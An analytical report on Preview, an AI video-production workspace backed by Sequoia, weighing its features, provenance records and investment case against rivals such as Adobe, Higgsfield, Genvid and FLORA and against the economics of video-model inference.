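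Sequoia's description of the tracking of characters, locations and props is harder to interpret, because it fits three different features. Preview could just label shots, so that a search for "Mila" finds seven of them. It could also send the right pictures of Mila to the model whenever a shot includes her. Genvid's *From Screenplay to Screen* describes a rival product that does roughly this, with a library of images for each character and set that the filmmaker can use as first frames. Most ambitiously, Preview could compare the finished takes and warn the artist if Mila's face has changed.

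Even simple labels would be useful. If the client decides after the review that the flask needs a silver lid, labels let the producer see at once that the change affects shots 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 12, which means about 120 new takes at 20 per shot. Otherwise, someone has to look through the commercial for every appearance of the flask, which takes a minute for a 30-second film but days for a series. Only better models and better references, however, can stop the model from drawing the new lid differently in each shot.

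Sequoia says less about review than about any other feature. It says teams review work in Preview and describes the workspace as "multiplayer", so several people can work in it at once. It doesn't say whether clients can comment on a particular frame or whether a producer can lock a shot after approval. Agencies would want both, since clients make the final decision and often change their minds.

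Preview's part of the job ends with the handover to an editor, which suggests that its timeline is for rough assembly and that finishing the film still requires Premiere or a similar program. Sequoia also says that Preview lets both halves of a hybrid production, the camera footage and the AI-generated footage, work together. For example, the agency could film shot 12 with a real flask and generate the rest. Preview would then have to store camera files, which are often far larger than generated clips. Sequoia doesn't say how it does this or what the editor receives.

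### The record for one accepted take

According to Sequoia, every asset in Preview has a complete record of how it was made (a provenance record). Neither Preview nor Sequoia has published an example, so the illustrative one below shows what a useful record would contain for take 14 of shot 7, in which Mila kneads dough.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project and take | Flask commercial, shot 7, take 14 |
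| Made by | Jovana, AI artist, 9 September 2026, 15:42 |
| Model | Video model A, version 2.1 |
| Prompt | Mila kneads dough at a wooden table, green flask on her left, warm light |
| First frame | Storyboard picture for shot 7, version 3 |
| References | Mila, version 2; flask, version 4; bakery, version 1 |
| Settings | 5 seconds, 1280 × 720, 24 frames per second, seed 48213 |
| Source of references | Mila: photographs of an actor who signed a consent form; flask: client's product photographs; bakery: image model B |
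| Changes afterwards | Cut to 2.5 seconds |
| Approved by | Director, 10 September; client, 11 September |
| File | flask_07_14.mp4, with a digital fingerprint to identify the exact file |

The seed is the number the software uses to generate the starting noise. With the same seed, model version and inputs, a team can usually recreate almost the same clip. They can't do this once the model maker withdraws that version, so a record of these settings doesn't replace the video file. A workspace's record may also have gaps, because some model makers don't reveal the seed and some change a model without renaming it.

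One record is rarely enough to show where an image came from. The first frame of take 14 is also a generated image, with its own prompt and model, and it depends on the pictures of Mila, which depend on the photographs of the actor. To find out where Mila's face came from, a producer has to follow the records back through each step. Genvid calls its version of these linked records an asset provenance graph. If the artist found one of the pictures on the internet and uploaded it without a note, the producer can't trace it any further, even if the software logged every later step.

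Keeping such records by hand is realistic for a small job. At two minutes per record, logging the 12 accepted takes would require 24 minutes, and logging all 240 would require eight hours. A feature film with 1,500 generated shots and 20 takes of each would have 30,000 takes, which would require 1,000 hours. Automatic records are therefore much more valuable to film studios than to an agency that makes one short commercial. How much they help with rights clearance depends partly on the law.

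Software can automatically log only what happens inside it, which is a good reason for Preview to offer generation as well as storage. If Jovana generated take 14 on a model maker's own site and uploaded the file, Preview would record little more than her name and the upload time. The same gap can appear after the handover, because Adobe's assistant can create new video inside Premiere. An editor who needs one more second of Mila could generate it there, outside Preview's record. PR0TA, a competitor, offers plugins for Premiere and Resolve, according to its *Generative AI for Professional Filmmaking*. Such a plugin could keep the records attached to the clips during editing, but it is unknown whether Preview has one.

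### What outsiders have checked

Everything specific about Preview's features comes from its investor Sequoia. *Srpski startap Preview prikupio $12 miliona!* describes similar needs in professional productions, including shooting scripts, versions, approvals and a record of how each shot was made. This supports the claim that productions have these needs, but not that Preview meets them.

Searches found no independent test of the product, manual, price list or review by a named user. They also didn't find the company's own website, though VCBacked lists an e-mail address at preview.io. Other writing about the product may exist but is hard to find, because Preview was open only to invited users until at least the spring and shares its name with the image viewer on every Mac.

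The best sign that the software works is Sequoia's count of more than 100 active studios, if that count is accurate. Sequoia says they include agencies that make commercials for Fortune 500 brands, studios that work mainly with AI, and Hollywood filmmakers. It also says customers call Preview the most significant tool in their work, but names none of them. The count could include studios that tried Preview on only one commercial as well as those that use it for every project.

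In an afternoon, an outsider with an account could replace the picture of the flask in the flask commercial and see whether Preview finds all six shots that use it, including any that an artist forgot to label. They could also export take 14 to Premiere, cut it, and check whether the editor can still find out which model and photographs it came from.

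## Sequoia's case: the workspace will earn the most

When Sequoia Capital announced the investment, it argued that AI video will be a very large business and that much of the money will go to whoever makes the software a creative team uses all day, which is why it expects Preview to become valuable. Sequoia owns part of Preview, so it benefits if customers and other investors believe this. Outsiders can check its observations about today's models and tools, but its claims about money are forecasts.

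### From better models to a valuable workspace

Sequoia starts from the claim that video models are now expressive enough to become "the new camera". In its view, film-makers no longer need expert animators or a $100 million budget, and are limited mainly by their creativity and the cost of inference (running a trained model to produce output).

Sequoia's observation is generous. Genre.ai's Kalshi commercial showed in 2025 that generated clips can replace filmed ones in a short advertisement, and the models have improved since. A long conversation between two actors is harder to generate, because their faces, voices and the room all have to stay the same for minutes. Sequoia doesn't specify which kinds of shot it means.

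Sequoia's complaint about existing tools is easier to confirm. It writes that they are still built on the assumption that someone has to capture, upload, store and edit enormous files. The startup CoCreate, which automates some of this work, says in its Y Combinator launch post, *CoCreate*, that professional teams spend days copying files, matching sound to picture and making proxies (smaller copies that are easier to edit) before editing starts. It says this can take nearly half of a big shoot's time and budget, though it has an interest in a high estimate.

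Generated clips need little of that preparation. Instead, the team has hundreds of takes to compare, along with the prompts and reference images used to make them. But the older tools still suit the filmed parts of a hybrid production, so a studio that adopts Preview will probably keep paying for them.

Sequoia forecasts that "many billions of dollars of inference will run through this category", but gives no date or calculation. The media platform each::labs has a $20 million run rate, so it would take 50 companies like it to reach $1 billion.

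If a second of generated video cost 20 cents, the flask commercial's 240 takes would cost $240, and a feature film with 30,000 takes of the same length would cost $30,000. A billion dollars would pay for about 33,000 such films or 4.2 million such commercials. Even at ten times the price, it would pay for about 3,300 films made almost entirely with AI.

Feature films alone are therefore unlikely to lead to many billions of dollars in inference spending. Most of that spending would have to come from advertising and online video, where a company may want hundreds of versions of the same clip. Some of those customers will never need shot lists or approvals, so spending on AI video could reach many billions while only a small part goes through professional workspaces.

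Sequoia's most important forecast is that "value will accrue to where the work actually happens", meaning the platform where a team makes its decisions and keeps its records. It doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that a workspace holding a project's references and approvals is hard to leave halfway through. The workspace's maker can also influence which models the team uses, and may get discounts from model makers in return.

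This is also the most doubtful part of the argument, because a team can use a program all day while its maker keeps little of what the team pays. If a studio pays Preview $100 for generation and Preview passes $90 to the model maker, Preview's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, is 10%. At that margin, $1 billion of customer spending would leave $100 million for all the competing workspaces, before they paid any salaries. A workspace benefits from a large volume of inference only if customers pay a markup or a separate subscription.

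Finally, Sequoia believes Preview will be the winning platform, and writes that there is "simply nothing like it in the market". That is an exaggeration, because Mito AI also offers film-makers a shared workspace with several models. SiliconANGLE's *Mito AI raises $4.5M to empower video professionals with AI tools* (2026) names Sequoia among Mito's backers, though it is unclear from the wording whether the firm itself or one of its scouts invested. Scouts make small investments on a venture firm's behalf.

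### What the customer figures leave out

Sequoia's main evidence for Preview itself is that more than 100 studios are "actively using" it. Sequoia also says customers call Preview "the single source of truth from which all downstream inference flows". If that is accurate, at least some teams already generate their footage through Preview instead of on the model makers' own sites, as the investment case requires.

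Fejes has also claimed on LinkedIn that studios were using Preview for hybrid films due on streaming platforms this year, Tătaru reported in August. Outsiders will be able to check this when the films are released. A film with Preview in its credits would be much better evidence than a customer count, but Tătaru's report doesn't name any of the films.

Preview also reportedly has a waiting list of 3,000, though neither Sequoia's announcement nor Tătaru's report mentions one, and it is unclear whether the number counts people or companies. It deserves little weight because joining a waiting list is usually free and many people join out of curiosity. If one in twenty became a paying user, Preview would gain 150 users.

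These figures don't show Preview's revenue, which depends on the number of paid users, or seats, and how much they spend on generation. If all 100 studios paid for ten seats at $100 per seat a month, Preview would earn $1.2 million a year from subscriptions, less than the $1.5 million that Walker's investor considered too low for a Series A. If only 30 studios paid, it would earn $360,000.

Retention, the share of customers who stay, is also unknown. It matters more for film software than for most products because film work comes in projects, and an agency might use Preview heavily for a six-week campaign and then cancel. If 5% of the studios left each month, 54 of the original 100 would remain after a year, and Preview would need 46 new ones to get back to 100. Sequoia has probably seen the monthly figures, so its investment is mild evidence that they were good. But seed investors often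 invest before there is enough history to judge retention, and Preview was still open only to invited users in the spring.

### Cursor's growth and its sale to SpaceX

Because there is so little public evidence about Preview, much of Sequoia's case rests on a comparison with Cursor, a code editor in which programmers use AI models to write and correct software. Sequoia says the film industry lacks a "Cursor for video". The product newsletter Product Hunt had already applied that label to an editing tool called Clik in *Cursor for video* (2025), and another startup had introduced itself in Y Combinator's *Narrative* as Cursor for professional video editors.

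Cursor's sales explain the label's appeal. Anysphere, the San Francisco startup that makes Cursor, began in 2022. According to Techzine (2026), its annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million in early 2025 to over $2 billion a year later. Techzine put annual revenue from business customers at about $2.6 billion when Anysphere agreed to its sale in June.

Cursor achieved this largely with other companies' models. Its users could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX acquires AI unicorn Cursor in $60 billion deal*. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, so Cursor was buying its most important supply from its competitors.

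SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. In April it proposed either to buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for a partnership, according to Free Press Journal. Anysphere was then reportedly discussing an investment at a $50 billion valuation. The merger agreement is dated 16 June and values Anysphere at $60.0 billion, according to SpaceX's SEC filing, as reported in Open's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The sale took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*), one day after the news of Preview's funding.

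The price was about 23 times Cursor's annual revenue. SpaceX paid in its own shares, which had begun trading only days before the agreement, so how much Anysphere's owners make depends on the share price when they sell.

Searches found no reliable figure for Cursor's gross margin, which would be the most useful number for judging Preview's prospects. Cursor's explanation of the sale suggests that its margins were not comfortable. The company said SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run, according to *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026). It would have had less reason to want its own models if it had earned comfortable margins on other companies' models. Cursor is therefore strong evidence that a workspace can win customers and sell for a very high price, but much weaker evidence that it can keep what those customers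 spend.

### What happened when a supplier wanted to leave

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new models before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of control. It said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

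Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's supply. It already offered Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX's AI business in July, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly. OpenAI let its deadline pass and agreed on 2 December to keep supplying the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The new agreement covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models and strengthens protections around how SpaceX can use their output, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

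The dispute shows a risk for Preview's investors, because a sale could make Preview lose some of its models. If Google bought Preview, for example, ByteDance might withdraw Seedance or demand a higher price. A buyer that expected this would pay less for the company. The dispute had a lot to do with Musk, though, so it doesn't show that model makers generally want to cut off workspaces. Nobody has published Preview's contracts with model makers, so it is unknown whether they contain a similar clause.

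Preview would also have less bargaining power. OpenAI had a commercial reason to return to a product with billions of dollars in sales, but a model maker could lose 100 studios as customers without much effect on its revenue.

### How far film-making resembles programming

The comparison with Cursor works best for the choice of models. A programmer in Cursor can switch to a better model the day it comes out without leaving the project, and a director in Preview should be able to do the same. As long as several companies make good models and the best one keeps changing, programmers and directors have a reason to work in software that is independent of those companies. Cursor has lost some of this appeal now that a model maker owns it.

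But Cursor's success is no evidence that keeping the record is valuable, because programmers usually keep the history of their code in Git, a separate, free system. The code is in text files that any editor can open, so a programmer can leave Cursor in an afternoon. A studio that left Preview might lose the links between its takes, references and approvals, depending on what Preview lets it export. That risk could help Preview keep its customers longer than Cursor does, but it might also stop a careful producer from putting a two-year series into a young startup's software.

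A larger difference is that software can check code by running it. An AI agent can write a function, run the tests, read the error message and try again for hours with nobody watching, and someone pays for the inference each time. No test can establish whether Mila's laugh in the flask commercial is convincing. Software can check a clip's length, and perhaps whether her face has changed, but the director still has to watch the takes. If 2,000 takes of shot 11 were generated overnight, somebody would have to look through almost three hours of footage in the morning.

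This makes Sequoia's forecast of enormous inference spending less likely, because extra takes are worth generating only if people have time for them. It also makes a good workspace more useful, since people still have to compare takes and record decisions. Preview may therefore be better off charging for seats than for generation.

Charging by the seat limits Preview's revenue because far fewer people make films and commercials for a living than write software. At $100 a month, Preview would need about 2.2 million paid seats to match Cursor's $2.6 billion in revenue, which is more than it could sell. It could charge more per person, because producers are used to large bills. Invideo estimates that hiring a specialist to plan a shoot costs at least $5,000, so a studio might accept paying several hundred dollars a month for each artist instead.

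In the earlier illustration, however, Preview's investors would make ten times their money if the company reached a value of $610 million, about a hundredth of Cursor's price. At Cursor's ratio of price to revenue, that would take about $26 million a year in sales, or 22,000 seats at $100 a month. A buyer would probably pay a lower multiple for a company that grew more slowly than Cursor, so Preview would likely need more revenue than that. Revenue on this scale is still plausible for professional film software, provided that studios will pay for the workspace itself and not just for the footage that other companies' models generate.

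## The opposing case: model makers, established software and rival startups

Sequoia could be right that the workspace will earn the most and still lose its money on Preview, because customers may choose another company's workspace. ByteDance and Google have built editing tools around their own models, Adobe has put video models into Premiere, and several startups sell products much like Preview's. The sceptics below write about CapCut, Adobe or a far larger startup called Higgsfield without naming Preview, but most of their arguments apply to Preview too.

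### Model makers with their own editors

ByteDance makes one of the best video models and also owns CapCut, a video editor. In the spring of 2026 it added the model, Seedance 2.0, to CapCut's paid version in the United States, Japan and many other countries. Google and Adobe also have both a video generator and an editor, though DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* argues that the combination sets ByteDance apart because its competitors have only one or the other. CapCut does reach far more people than most AI products, with a reported 736 million monthly users on phones. If one in a thousand of them made video for a living, that would be 736,000 people, compared with the 22,000 paid seats Preview needed in the earlier illustration.

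ByteDance can also undercut any workspace that buys its model. It sells Seedance 2.0 to outside software for $0.30 per second of video with sound. At that price, the flask commercial's 240 five-second takes would cost a workspace $360, and it would have to charge customers $400 to keep a tenth of the revenue. If a second of video costs ByteDance $0.20 to generate (it hasn't published the real figure), ByteDance's CapCut could sell the same takes for $240 and break even.

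An agency would hardly notice a saving of $160 on a commercial. On a feature film with 30,000 takes, the difference would be $20,000, which is still small next to the crew's salaries. Price matters much more to an online shop that tests thousands of advertisements a month, but it has less use for shot lists and approvals.

A bigger danger for Preview is that new models do part of the workspace's job. Seedance 2.0 can generate several shots, including the cuts between them, as one clip of up to 15 seconds, which helps the characters look the same throughout. Sacra's company profile *Higgsfield* describes a tool built on the newer Seedance 2.5 that makes clips of up to 30 seconds from as many as 50 references. The whole flask commercial would fit into one such clip, so the team could compare 20 versions of a single file, with much less to label and arrange than 240 separate takes. It would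 still need to record the client's comments and find out which version the client approved, but a shared folder might be enough for that.

In August, Google also used its control over prices to introduce cheap drafts in Flow, its own film-making tool (Google, 2026). Users can generate clips for fewer credits at 360p, which has a quarter of the pixels of 720p, and then upscale the one they like. Since teams reject most takes, this could remove a large part of their bill. Preview can offer the same saving only if Google sells drafts to outside software at a similar discount. Flow also lets users set the first and last frame of a clip and export in 4K. It has a library of images and other assets that users can refer to in a prompt by typing "@", according to Google's *New ways to create and refine content in Flow*.

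But these tools don't suit every professional job. CapCut blocks reference images that contain real faces, so the agency couldn't upload its photographs of the actor who plays Mila, even with her signed consent. ByteDance and Google also have less reason than Preview to offer each other's models. Six Hollywood studios have demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material, and they may not want to keep unreleased films in ByteDance's software.

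ByteDance also sells its best models to Higgsfield, which competes with ByteDance's CapCut for advertisers. Sacra warns that several model makers both supply Higgsfield and compete with it, and that they could raise prices or restrict access. So far, ByteDance seems to prefer the sales. A model maker that withheld its model from workspaces would lose customers to the next-best model, unless its own was much better.

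Intel Capital's *Our Investment in Higgsfield AI* argues that good models make the software above them more valuable, because choosing and combining models for each task gets harder as the number of models grows. Intel Capital owns part of Higgsfield, so, like Sequoia, it has a financial interest in this conclusion. It also expects Higgsfield to get better at these choices by learning from what its users generate and keep. That favours the platform with the most users, and Higgsfield has tens of millions, while Preview has reported about 100 studios.

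Runway's recent direction also suggests that not all model makers will compete for the workspace. It raised $315 million in February at a valuation of $5.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026). Sacra lists it among Higgsfield's direct competitors because of its film-making tools. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI video startup Higgsfield nears a $15bn valuation, Bloomberg reports*, writes that Runway has been moving away from advertising and towards world models, which simulate environments for robots and games. Runway also supplies its video model to Adobe, whose editor competes with Runway's own tools.

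### Adobe and the tools editors already use

Preview's part of a production ends when the footage goes to an editor, who often works in Adobe Premiere. Adobe already has customers at that stage and can add the earlier steps one at a time. Sacra argues that people who already edit in software from Adobe or the design company Canva, and already have a contract with that company, have good reasons to generate video there too.

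Since September, Premiere users have been able to generate video directly on the timeline. Adobe's *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations* (2026) describes a tool that uses reference frames from the surrounding edit to make the new clip match. The editor can choose Adobe's own Firefly model or one from Google, Kling, Runway or Luma. Adobe sells its competitors' models alongside its own, so independent startups aren't the only companies that can offer a choice of models.

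Adobe has also been adding tools for the work that comes before editing. In November, Adobe (2026) listed several new features in Firefly, its online studio for generating images and video. One is a board on which teams connect models and editing steps and share the result. Users can also save pictures as reusable elements and refer to them in later prompts, much as the agency would with Mila and the flask. An AI assistant can turn an idea into a sequence of connected shots. In October, Adobe had already given Firefly a shared workspace for generating clips, organising them and putting them on a timeline.

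Adobe has Frame.io for storing and reviewing footage. Jon Peddie Research reports that a new feature, Frame.io Drive, lets people work with shared projects as if the files were on their own computers. Since September, all Frame.io users have been able to stream full-resolution footage into Premiere without downloading it. Both features weaken Sequoia's complaint that older tools make people move enormous files, and are especially useful for hybrid productions.

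Adobe can keep many of these customers without a better product than Preview's. An agency that already uses Premiere can try the new features without approving a new supplier, training anyone or worrying that a young startup will run out of money mid-campaign. Film-makers also know Adobe well. According to Adobe (2026), 85% of those at this year's Sundance festival chose its products.

However, Adobe's tools are spread over several programs, and many Firefly features are still in beta. The Premiere tool seems to be for filling gaps. Adobe's example is an editor who needs one more shot to cover an awkward transition, which is a very different job from producing a commercial with 240 takes.

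Weber Wong, founder of the startup FLORA, thinks Adobe's approach is fundamentally wrong for AI. In *The Creative Environment for the Generative Era*, Wong (2026) writes that people build a film piece by piece in a traditional editor, whereas AI gives them a rough version of the whole film at once, which they then refine. He argues that this calls for a new interface, as personal computers did when Adobe began in 1982. Wong sells such an interface, but his point about the process is reasonable, since a timeline is a poor place to compare 20 takes of one shot.

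FLORA has since added some of the functions that Wong seemed to leave to editors. Its users can now stitch clips together without moving them to another program, IT Brief Australia reports. Adobe is adding boards and FLORA is adding editing, so both are getting closer to the combination that Sequoia describes as distinctive to Preview.

In *Adobe MAX 2026*, a report on Adobe's November conference, Beier (2026) concludes that AI video and audio are most useful before the final cut, and that the real test in production is the handover. This is encouraging for Preview, which handles planning and generation, while Premiere is strongest in the final cut. But a workspace that exports poorly to Premiere would fail at the handover, and Preview's export is one of the features Sequoia hasn't described.

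Adobe plans to make that handover easier by letting other companies' AI agents edit its native project files from early 2027, according to Stout in *Adobe MAX 2026 Premiere updates*. Preview might then be able to deliver the flask commercial as a Premiere project, with every shot in place and the rejected takes in labelled bins. But its rivals could do the same, so a smooth handover would no longer be a reason to choose one workspace over another.

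### Startups with similar products

Startups that buy the same models can't easily offer better footage than each other, so they have to compete on price or on software, which others can imitate. Sacra warns that even Higgsfield could lose its advantage in camera controls as AI video tools become more alike, and that competition would then shift to price and computing costs. A small company with the same suppliers would have even less protection.

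Higgsfield, based in San Francisco, combines more than 50 models with tools for making advertisements and films. It raised $400 million in August at a valuation of $5.4 billion, days after the news of Preview's funding. Higgsfield (2026) gave its annualised revenue at the time as $700 million and said it worked for 390 of the Fortune 500 companies. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue reached $1.35 billion at the end of October. At that rate, Higgsfield takes in $12 million, the total Preview has raised, in a little over three days.

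Annualised revenue can overstate a company's size if a good month doesn't last. Subscriptions now bring in just over 60% of Higgsfield's revenue, down from more than 90%, as customers spend more on extra generation, which they can stop buying at any time. The Fortune 500 figure may also include companies where only a few employees have accounts. But nearly a million people pay for subscriptions, and Higgsfield reported in September that it had recently stopped burning cash.

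This makes Sequoia's forecast of many billions of dollars in inference spending more believable. One platform alone has passed a rate of $1 billion a year, and most of the demand comes from advertising, as the forecast would require. Like Cursor, Higgsfield has built a very large business while relying heavily on other companies' models, but it is also Preview's rival.

Investors are likely to give Higgsfield much more money. The growth investor TCV and the chipmaker Nvidia joined its funding round in October, though TrustList's *Higgsfield adds TCV and NVIDIA to its Series B for AI video* notes that the company didn't disclose the amount. On 7 December, Bloomberg reported that Higgsfield was close to new funding at a valuation of about $15 billion, which would take the round's total past $1.5 billion.

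That would value Higgsfield at about 11 times its annualised revenue, roughly half the ratio SpaceX paid for Cursor. At Higgsfield's ratio, Preview would need annual sales of about $55 million to reach the $610 million value in the earlier illustration, compared with $26 million at Cursor's.

Higgsfield mostly serves social media marketers, so it may not care much about a studio that wants 30 seats and a careful approval process. It has shown some interest in films, though. Stanciuc reports that 15 people used its software to make *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action film, in May. Higgsfield has published the film's project files, so anyone can examine the whole production in its workspace. No production made in Preview is public in this way.

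FLORA is closer to Preview in size and target customers. It raised $42 million in January in a Series A led by Redpoint Ventures, bringing its total to $52 million, more than four times Preview's. Emery Wells of Frame.io is one of the investors. Wong names the design firm Pentagram and the film studio Lionsgate among the customers, and IT Brief Australia adds Nike and Netflix. In *FLORA*, the startup programme a16z speedrun was already calling the company "Cursor for creatives" when it had eight employees.

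Genvid has the product most like Preview, and it is aimed at large studios. The software files each generated clip under a project, scene and shot, and stores the model, prompt, settings, user and time. A producer can cap a shot's budget or require approval from the legal department. The data follows a scheme that Disney, Warner Bros. and five other major film companies helped develop, so their existing systems should be able to read it. Genvid says its customers manage some of the largest entertainment franchises and that it has worked on Emmy-winning productions, but it doesn't name the customers. Searches found no figure for its funding.

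Unlike Preview, Genvid publishes its prices. Its plan for teams of up to ten people costs $119 per person a month, or $99 if they pay for a year. Both prices are close to the $100 assumed for Preview in the earlier illustrations. Genvid's team customers can also connect their own account with Higgsfield or another provider and pay that company for generation, in which case Genvid earns nothing from the footage. If studios come to expect this arrangement, Preview will have trouble adding a markup to generation, and most of its revenue will have to come from seats.

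The other startups are harder to assess:

- LTX Studio turns scripts into storyboards and rough previews, mainly so that film and television companies can judge a project before paying for a shoot. It has its own video model, LTX-2, which a studio can run on its own computers. Searches found no funding figure or named customers.
- Flick has raised $6 million from investors including True Ventures and Lightspeed. Chowdhry reports that it wants film-makers to direct without thinking about prompts, and that its residency programme has produced more than ten short films, but names no paying customers.
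- MITO, the shared workspace that may have some of Sequoia's money behind it, has raised $4.5 million.

New competitors are still arriving. Cascade, from founders who worked at the production company Dimension Studio and the visual effects company DNEG, opened its test version to the public this year. TV Technology's *Hollywood Filmmakers Launch AI Production Platform Cascade* describes Cascade as a single platform that keeps characters consistent from shot to shot and combines AI footage with live action. Sequoia says much the same about Preview and hybrid productions.

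### Is there really nothing like it?

The table below compares the six rivals on the main features Sequoia attributes to Preview. A dash means no public description of the feature turned up, so the product may still have it.

| Rival | Canvas | Timeline | Choice of models | Asset tracking | Review | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORA | Yes | — | More than 50 | Reusable characters and styles | Comments, version history | Partial: the canvas shows each step |
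| Flick | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| MITO | — | — | Yes | — | — | — |
| LTX Studio | — | — | — | Reusable elements | — | — |
| Higgsfield | — | — | More than 50 | Versioned files, reusable characters | Comments, approvals | — |
| Genvid | — | Yes | Yes | Yes, by scene and shot | Signed approvals | Yes |

Genvid has five of the six features and lacks only a documented canvas. FLORA has a canvas and most of the rest, but it arranges work as a network of steps and has no documented timeline. Adobe covers the first five columns if a customer uses Firefly, Premiere and Frame.io together. Sequoia's statement that there is "simply nothing like it in the market" is therefore wrong in any ordinary sense, though perhaps no other single product has all six features.

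The comparison is also slightly unfair to the rivals, because Preview's six features come from an investor's two short descriptions. Most of the rivals' entries come from their own marketing, but a customer can read Genvid's price list or FLORA's *Changelog* (2026), which dates each new feature.

Higgsfield's entry in the last column is blank, but the company does offer a different legal safeguard. Its team plan checks finished clips for resemblance to famous people, characters and logos. In the company's own test, the check was right 86.6% of the time for video, according to Sacra. The check can flag a clip that looks like a famous cartoon character, but it can't establish which pictures the artist used to make the clip.

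### Preview's possible reply

Preview could answer that professional teams need these features to work together. If the client asked for the silver lid on the flask, Preview would keep the list of affected shots, the new takes and the client's approval linked in one project. A team using FLORA for the canvas and Frame.io for approvals would have to maintain those links by hand.

This is a good argument against using a collection of separate tools, and probably the best reason to choose Preview over Adobe today. It is much weaker against Genvid, which also connects planning, generation, approval and records, and also advertises itself as a "single source of truth", the phrase Sequoia attributes to Preview's customers. Preview would have to beat Genvid by being more pleasant to work in. Genvid mostly describes its handling of budgets, compliance and approvals, which appeals to the producer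 who signs the contract, while Sequoia emphasises Preview's canvas and says customers love the product. Artists who like a tool can persuade an agency to buy it, but a large studio's lawyers and accountants may insist on Genvid's controls.

Rivals can also copy a combination of features. FLORA introduced reusable characters and styles in March, and Adobe announced saved elements for its assistant in November. Genvid would need to add a canvas to match Sequoia's list, but it already has the underlying structure of shots, versions and approvals, which is probably harder to build. Preview's best protection would be to become the place where studios keep their current projects before rivals catch up, and that requires studios to use most of its features. A studio that plans in a spreadsheet, reviews in Frame.io and opens Preview only to generate clips could switch to a cheaper generator within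 a day.

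## Are video models interchangeable, and who keeps the money spent on them?

Switching between video models is easy only while several of them are good enough. A workspace that offers every model benefits if no model stays ahead for long and their makers compete on price. If one model becomes indispensable, its maker can hurt the workspace by raising the price or offering the model only in its own editor.

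The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly favours neutral workspaces. The leading model has changed every few months, and cheap alternatives have multiplied. But cheap generation doesn't automatically make a workspace profitable, since its competitors can get the same low prices and customers will expect to pay less too.

### How long a model stays ahead

The best public evidence comes from blind votes. People compare two clips without knowing which models made them, and the ranking site turns their choices into Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. Only the difference between two scores matters. On the usual scale,

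chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

so a lead of 22 points means winning 53% of the votes, and a lead of 112 points means winning 66%.

Google's Veo 3.1 led in December 2025 with 1,386 points, just ahead of OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, according to SiliconFlow's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025). By 12 May 2026, Arena (2026) had ByteDance first with 1,457 points, Alibaba second with 1,435 and Google third with 1,372. In early September, Alibaba's new Wan 3.0 entered Arena's top three, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site. Ten weeks later, Wan 3.0 was eighth, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in sixth and Seedance 2.5 in seventh, according to the digest's November edition.

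Other rankings had different winners. ByteDance held first and third place on Artificial Analysis, another voting site, when The Information checked, apparently in mid-2025. Grok Imagine 1.0, from xAI, took first place there in early 2026, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. In October, the Chinese company MiniMax won the SuperCLUE test of image-to-video models, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). In November, MAGI-2, from the Chinese startup Sand.ai, took first place for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026).

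For part of 2026, though, two models were well ahead of the rest. Around June, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 shared first place in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with 1,211 points each, 112 more than Kling 3.0 Omni in third. The site listed no available API (which lets outside software use a model) for either, although ByteDance was already selling Seedance 2.0 through its cloud services. A workspace that couldn't get either model would have lost about two in three comparisons against them.

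Below those two, the models were nearly equal. Only 27 points separated third place from thirteenth, which means the third-placed model would win about 54% of votes against the thirteenth. Yet the makers of these eleven models charged from 7 to 50 cents per second, and the most expensive, Sora 2 Pro, came thirteenth.

These votes measure how much people like a single clip, not whether Mila's face stays the same through all 12 shots of the flask commercial, which matters more to an agency. Some models also refuse certain jobs. 快科技 notes that SuperCLUE gave zero points for tasks a model wouldn't complete, for example because of limits on showing real people, which lowered the scores of Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash.

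A model that anyone can download offers some protection against a supplier that withholds its own. In about June, the best downloadable model in Artificial Analysis' ranking for video with sound would have lost about four in five votes against the leaders. By mid-November, a downloadable model had reached the top three by quality, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Sand.ai also plans to release MAGI-2 for download. The model has 480 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it too big for an ordinary studio's computers, but a specialist company could run it for many studios.

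### Several models on one job

The company fal already does this, offering developers more than 600 models for generating media through one interface. Some are open models that fal runs on its own network of computers, and others belong to companies such as Google, which use fal to reach more customers.

In an interview with Sequoia Capital, fal's team said that over two quarters, apparently in 2025, about half of the five most popular models dropped out of the top five within 30 days. Its 100 largest customers each used 14 models at the same time, though that count includes models that make still images or sharpen finished video, which aren't substitutes for Veo. But fal's founders also said that customers usually combine one expensive video model with a cheaper one for large volumes, and that the preferred model of each kind keeps changing.

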